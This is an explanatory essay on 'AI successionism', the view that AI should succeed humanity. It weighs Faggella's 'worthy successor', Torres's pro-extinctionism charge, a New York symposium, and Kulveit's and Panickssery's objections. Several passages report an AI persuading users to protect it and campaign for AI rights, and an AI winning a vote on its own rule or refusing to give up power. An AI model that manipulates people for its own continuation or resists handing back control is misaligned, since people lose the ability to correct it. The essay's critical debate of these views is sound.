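Futurism's headline, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, went further than the essay. Landymore had good grounds for the word "top", since Price wrote of top industry figures "untroubled" by the possibility that AI might push humanity aside. But the headline presented their lack of concern as a secret hope. "Secretly" is an odd word for people who gave their opinions to a national newspaper under their own names, and Sutton's conditional remark falls short of a hope. Landymore does note that Sutton neither runs a big technology firm nor designs its models. Landymore also dismisses the debate as having no meaningful effect on present reality, but then tells readers to be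 alarmed that such ideas have a foothold in AI.

Even a careful label can group people who disagree. Another of Price's examples is Larry Page, the Google co-founder, who reportedly argued that restraining digital minds would be wrong and that people should let them loose. Faggella wants much the same outcome, but he wants governments to coordinate and developers to slow down along the way. By 2026 Vox was using another label, "AI successionists", for people who think AI should succeed humanity.

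## Does a worthy successor mean human extinction?

A worthy successor, as Faggella defines it, would control the government and determine the future of life. Billions of people could still live under its rule, so the definition doesn't by itself call for human extinction. But a month after the San Francisco symposium, Torres cited it as an example of "pro-extinctionism", Torres's term for any view that human extinction would be acceptable or good.

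### Two senses of extinction

Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. If humans died out but left behind intelligent machines they had built, the extinction would be terminal but not final.

Torres uses the distinction to accuse people in Silicon Valley of misleading the public. When they say they want to prevent human extinction, most listeners assume they mean the survival of *Homo sapiens*. According to Torres, they often care only about final extinction, and many also count posthuman descendants as part of "humanity". Under that definition, our species could die out next year without it counting as "human extinction".

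Some people do rank the two outcomes this way. According to the notes to *Martin Rees*, The Trajectory's interview with the astrophysicist, Rees sees the real tragedy as wasting the chance to seed a much more diverse future, rather than losing our species.

Faggella uses "humanity" as most people do, so the accusation of wordplay doesn't fit him. His own definition contrasts the successor with "humanity", and he told Wired that AGI would probably end humanity.

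The label "pro-extinctionist" fits Faggella better. On Twitter he called "dumb apes forever" a bad ending for life on Earth, and he doesn't think a good future requires humans to survive forever. The writer David Shapiro goes further in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) and reads him as arguing for a moral duty to create a superior species "and then step aside". Faggella is probably a pro-extinctionist if the term includes everyone who would find human extinction acceptable under some conditions.

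But the label covers very different positions. Torres also quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that the resources that keep humans alive might one day do more good if they went to artificial creatures, and that we should then "engineer our extinction". In most of his published remarks, Faggella takes a weaker position, accepting that humans may go extinct one day without wanting to bring it about.

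Torres's distinction also has no separate category for the outcome Faggella most wants to avoid, in which humans die out and leave a powerful machine that carries nothing of value forward. That wouldn't be final extinction, because the machine would be a successor. So Faggella cares about more than whether something replaces us.

Davis's writing supports Torres's charge better than anything Torres quotes from Faggella. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) discusses an essay in which Davis proposed that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and called humans "an intermediary step", or a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the operating system. Teslo counts Davis among those who welcome our demise as a species.

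### Altman and Yudkowsky

Torres groups Faggella with Sam Altman and Eliezer Yudkowsky under the heading "digital eugenics". The term covers both people who want to become software and people who want separate machines to replace us.

Altman is among those who want to become software. He signed up with a startup called Nectome to have his brain preserved so that someone could later upload it to a computer. Torres argues that the upload wouldn't be Altman, because a program can be copied, and if one copy were in France and another in China, a single person would have to be in both places at once. On this view, a species would kill itself by uploading.

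If that's right, Altman would be mistaken about how to survive, which is different from not caring whether people survive. His plans for his own brain are also weak evidence of what he wants for everyone else.

Torres has since separated the two groups, writing in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that Altman "doesn't appear to be an AI successionist" because people like him want posthumans to be transformed versions of human beings. Torres still considers both groups pro-extinctionist, and complains that journalists who write only about successionists obscure the other group.

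Some people in that other group say they want ordinary humans to live alongside posthumans. Torres calls this the "coexistence view" and thinks it is totally implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted. Our treatment of other species gives the prediction some support. But people also spend a lot of money protecting animals that are no use to them, and posthumans who had once been human might have friends and relatives who were still ordinary humans. Even if Torres is right about what would happen, these people are not in favor of extinction, just as a person who wants higher speed limits is not in favor of car crashes. It would be fairer to say that they support something that Torres expects to end in extinction.

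Yudkowsky seems to share Faggella's view that good successors could be worth the loss of our species. Torres quotes him as saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if this were the only way, and a reliable way, to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun.

But Yudkowsky was answering a hypothetical question, and in practice he wants people to stop developing AI, as he argued in his 2023 Time essay, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down". Torres could reply that Yudkowsky objects to an AI that would kill us and leave nothing good behind, and might welcome a better one. That may well be true, but Yudkowsky's hypothetical trade is still far from Faggella's view that creating a worthy successor should be the great moral aim of AGI.

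Critics have made a similar complaint about Torres's broader work. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of loosely connected beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, including transhumanism. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* asks whether the label "actually tell[s] us anything".

### Would a slower transition answer the objection?

Faggella's best reply to critics is that his effort favors slowing AI down, as he told Wired. His podcast, The Trajectory, gives this some support. It lists a series on AGI governance and another on worthy successors, and in one episode Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, argues that AGI requires new global coordination.

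This separates Faggella from others who expect machines to take over. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports that Richard Sutton has argued that succession to AI is inevitable and that "we should not resist" it. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), wants people to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Faggella thinks a good succession would be difficult and could easily fail.

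Someone who fears that a badly designed AI will kill her children in ten years has good reason to welcome the delay, but it offers much less to someone who thinks humans should keep governing themselves.

A plan to delay superintelligence can also include an eventual transfer of control to AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a six-author proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI labs more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. Yet Teslo considers this proposal the most concrete account so far of a "handover", in which humanity survives but gives an AI control of its future.

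A slow transition would answer more of the objection if people could still refuse at the end. They would have decades to study the machines, argue about them and perhaps decide to remain in charge for good. Faggella leans towards the most radical destination on his grid, so he would presumably regard a permanent refusal as a great loss, and he would have to say whether he would respect it anyway.

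Robert Wright discussed the label with him in January 2026. According to Wright's outline of the conversation, they spent about six minutes on the question "Is Dan a 'successionist'?", but the outline doesn't give his answer. They then discussed several kinds of succession and compared successionism with accelerationism.

### The New York symposium

Faggella held the second symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its guest list is not evidence of who attended the first, held in a San Francisco mansion that June. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended the New York event on the condition that she quote only keynote speakers by name, and wrote about it for Vox in May 2026.

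Brad Carson, a former congressman, told the audience that he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Faggella called him brave for coming and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Carson's position is attractive because it rejects a choice that successionists tend to assume we face. People could use AI to cure diseases and make discoveries while keeping the important decisions for themselves. The best reply is that a machine might be conscious, and using a conscious machine as a tool would be slavery. Carson could answer that nobody should build conscious machines to use as tools. That seems right, but developers would need to know which machines are conscious, and Johnson says we don't know that.

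In his talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. He said the flame may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. If AI could carry it much further than we can, and reach kinds of value we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? He said people could either ask questions that tied their moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". The audience applauded loudly.

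Faggella's torch image gives us a reason to spread consciousness but not to replace humans, because you can light a second torch without putting out the first. To argue for replacement, he would need something like Shiller's claim that there aren't enough resources for both humans and their successors. The image also makes people sound like containers for something valuable, but a person's joys and pains are her own, and nobody carries them on if she dies.

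Samuel reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy. This is stronger evidence than Faggella's LinkedIn post about San Francisco, because it comes from a journalist who was there. But it doesn't show that the guests agreed with Faggella, since Carson attended and argued against him, and Samuel found the idea alarming.

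She did hear some radical views over drinks afterwards, when a couple of dozen guests moved to a hotel balcony. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution. He expected only a select group of people to survive. A researcher from a major AI company said it was fine if humans didn't survive at all, because AI had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on.

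The researcher's argument is weak even by Faggella's standards, because a machine can learn from human writing without being conscious. A library also preserves human writing, but that doesn't make it a worthy successor to humanity. The researcher's remark shows that at least one person at a major AI company accepts human extinction, but it doesn't show how many of his colleagues agree.

Samuel calls the movement "AI successionism" and defines its followers as people who think AI is our rightful heir and should take over, even if we go extinct. Not everyone at the symposium accepted the name. Some were transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve the species and keep some version of it going. Others were posthumanists, who want our descendants to move beyond humanity altogether.

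Her own answer is a new humanism. She argues that value is always value *to someone*, so there is no cosmic standpoint from which a better species could make us worthless, and "we're valuable to us". But she also thinks defending human beings exactly as they are isn't enough. Farming changed our diet and reshaped our jaws, and people will go on changing, so humanists need a way to decide which changes to welcome.

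The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in the interview *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), also wants a new humanism. She thinks the old one idealized a rational individual who determines his own life, and neglected the care that holds communities together.

A successionist could agree that value is always value to someone and point out that a conscious machine would be someone too. Samuel's argument gives humans a good reason to protect their own future, but it doesn't show that a future without us would be worse from a machine's point of view.

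### Why the idea spreads

Samuel has also argued on the podcast *The Gray Area* that successionism borrows old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, explains its appeal in more detail in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), where he asks why such ideas might spread "irrespective of their truth value".

Kulveit begins with the discomfort of working on AI. Many developers know the argument that much more powerful minds might escape our control, but they are building them anyway. They want to think of themselves as good people, and they may also be sad that machines will surpass human achievements and afraid of ending up on the losing side of history. A belief that removes this discomfort has an advantage in spreading, whether or not it is true. Successionism removes much of it by letting developers see the end of human rule as a good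 outcome and themselves as heroes for bringing it about.

People can build such a belief from ideas they already have. Kulveit's examples include the beliefs that humans are cruel and irrational, that AIs are like our children, and that history is moving towards machines anyway. He adds that AI systems may spread successionist ideas themselves, since a chatbot that persuades people it is conscious can gain their protection.

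He expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to AGI development. If successionism were more common among them, that would fit his explanation, but it would also fit the successionists' own, which is that people who know the technology best have thought hardest about where it leads.

None of this shows that successionism is false, since a belief that people hold for comfort can still be true. Kulveit knows this and puts his counterarguments in an appendix. One reader objected that it was bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar post about the appeal of AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about the spread of beliefs in AI doom.

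He argues that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen by default are good. This is a fair criticism of anyone who wants to race ahead, but it mostly doesn't apply to Faggella, because he agrees that the default is dangerous.

### What human survival is worth

If humans matter only because of the value they experience or create, a machine that produced more of it would have a better claim to the future. Shiller's argument about resources depends on this view, which Nina Panickssery rejects in *Why I am not a successionist*. She would prefer that our actual descendants spread to other planets, even if they did so more slowly and produced fewer total "utils", or units of value.

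Panickssery imagines chimpanzees raising llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, then peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She thinks this is a different kind of process from our evolution from chimp-like ancestors, however good the llamas are. The example is effective because the llamas kill nobody and may well run things better, yet they still seem to have wronged the chimpanzees.

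A successionist could say that the story is disturbing because the chimpanzees are sterilized, and that it would be much less so if they had freely chosen to have no more children. Panickssery's preference for her own descendants would remain, but it might look more like family loyalty than a moral principle that everyone has to accept. She agrees that trying to build a worthy successor makes sense if human extinction is nearly inevitable, so she and Faggella disagree mainly about whether to choose a successor when humanity could have survived.

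Kulveit argues that we don't understand consciousness or value very well, so replacing humanity might destroy something important that we hadn't noticed, and we couldn't undo the mistake. This argument applies even if one cares only about total value. Faggella can accept it as a reason to wait, but it is hard to say how much understanding would be enough to go ahead.

### Who could consent

Kulveit also argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. Faggella has at least treated succession as a question for the public. The notes to his interview on London Futurists describe a "political singularity", the point when the public realizes that the most important political question is whether, and under what conditions, to create an AI with godlike powers.

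A vote would be much better than a decision by a few companies, but it might not be enough. Voters can normally reverse a bad choice at the next election, but they couldn't reverse this one if the AI refused to give up power. Kulveit thinks people alive today have no right to make extinction-level decisions for everyone who might come after them. If he's right, even a unanimous vote for extinction would be wrong. A vote to hand over control while humans survived would be easier to defend, though it would still bind future generations.

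The machine's ability to persuade people further complicates consent. Kulveit notes that some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to become emotionally dependent on them and campaign for AI rights. A far more capable AI might win a referendum on its own rule without deserving to, so its success at persuading voters would be poor evidence that it was right.

Teslo raises the same problem about handover. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, once we had determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how we could determine that, and what part the consent of most of humanity would play. A few hundred engineers might be satisfied long before anyone else was consulted.

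### How common these views are

Torres thinks pro-extinctionism is "closer to the mainstream" of Silicon Valley than to the fringe, and Samuel describes successionism as highly influential. Some of Samuel's evidence is weak. She notes that Altman once posted to Verdon that "you cannot outaccelerate me", but this boast about speed doesn't show that he wants machines to replace humans.

After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo wrote that she had overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took our place. But successionism didn't seem popular or common to her there. She found support for handover much more common, including among people who want humanity to survive.

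In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), Connor Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover and that support is even higher inside AI companies. That is one writer's estimate, and people in the industry dispute where they stand. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has denied that he or his company supports handover. Williams doubts him because of his earlier writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

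These estimates are easier to reconcile if we distinguish handover from extinction. Many people who work on AI may be willing to give up human control, but far fewer would accept human extinction. Even handover has little support outside the field, and Williams calls it "extremely unpopular" with the general public.
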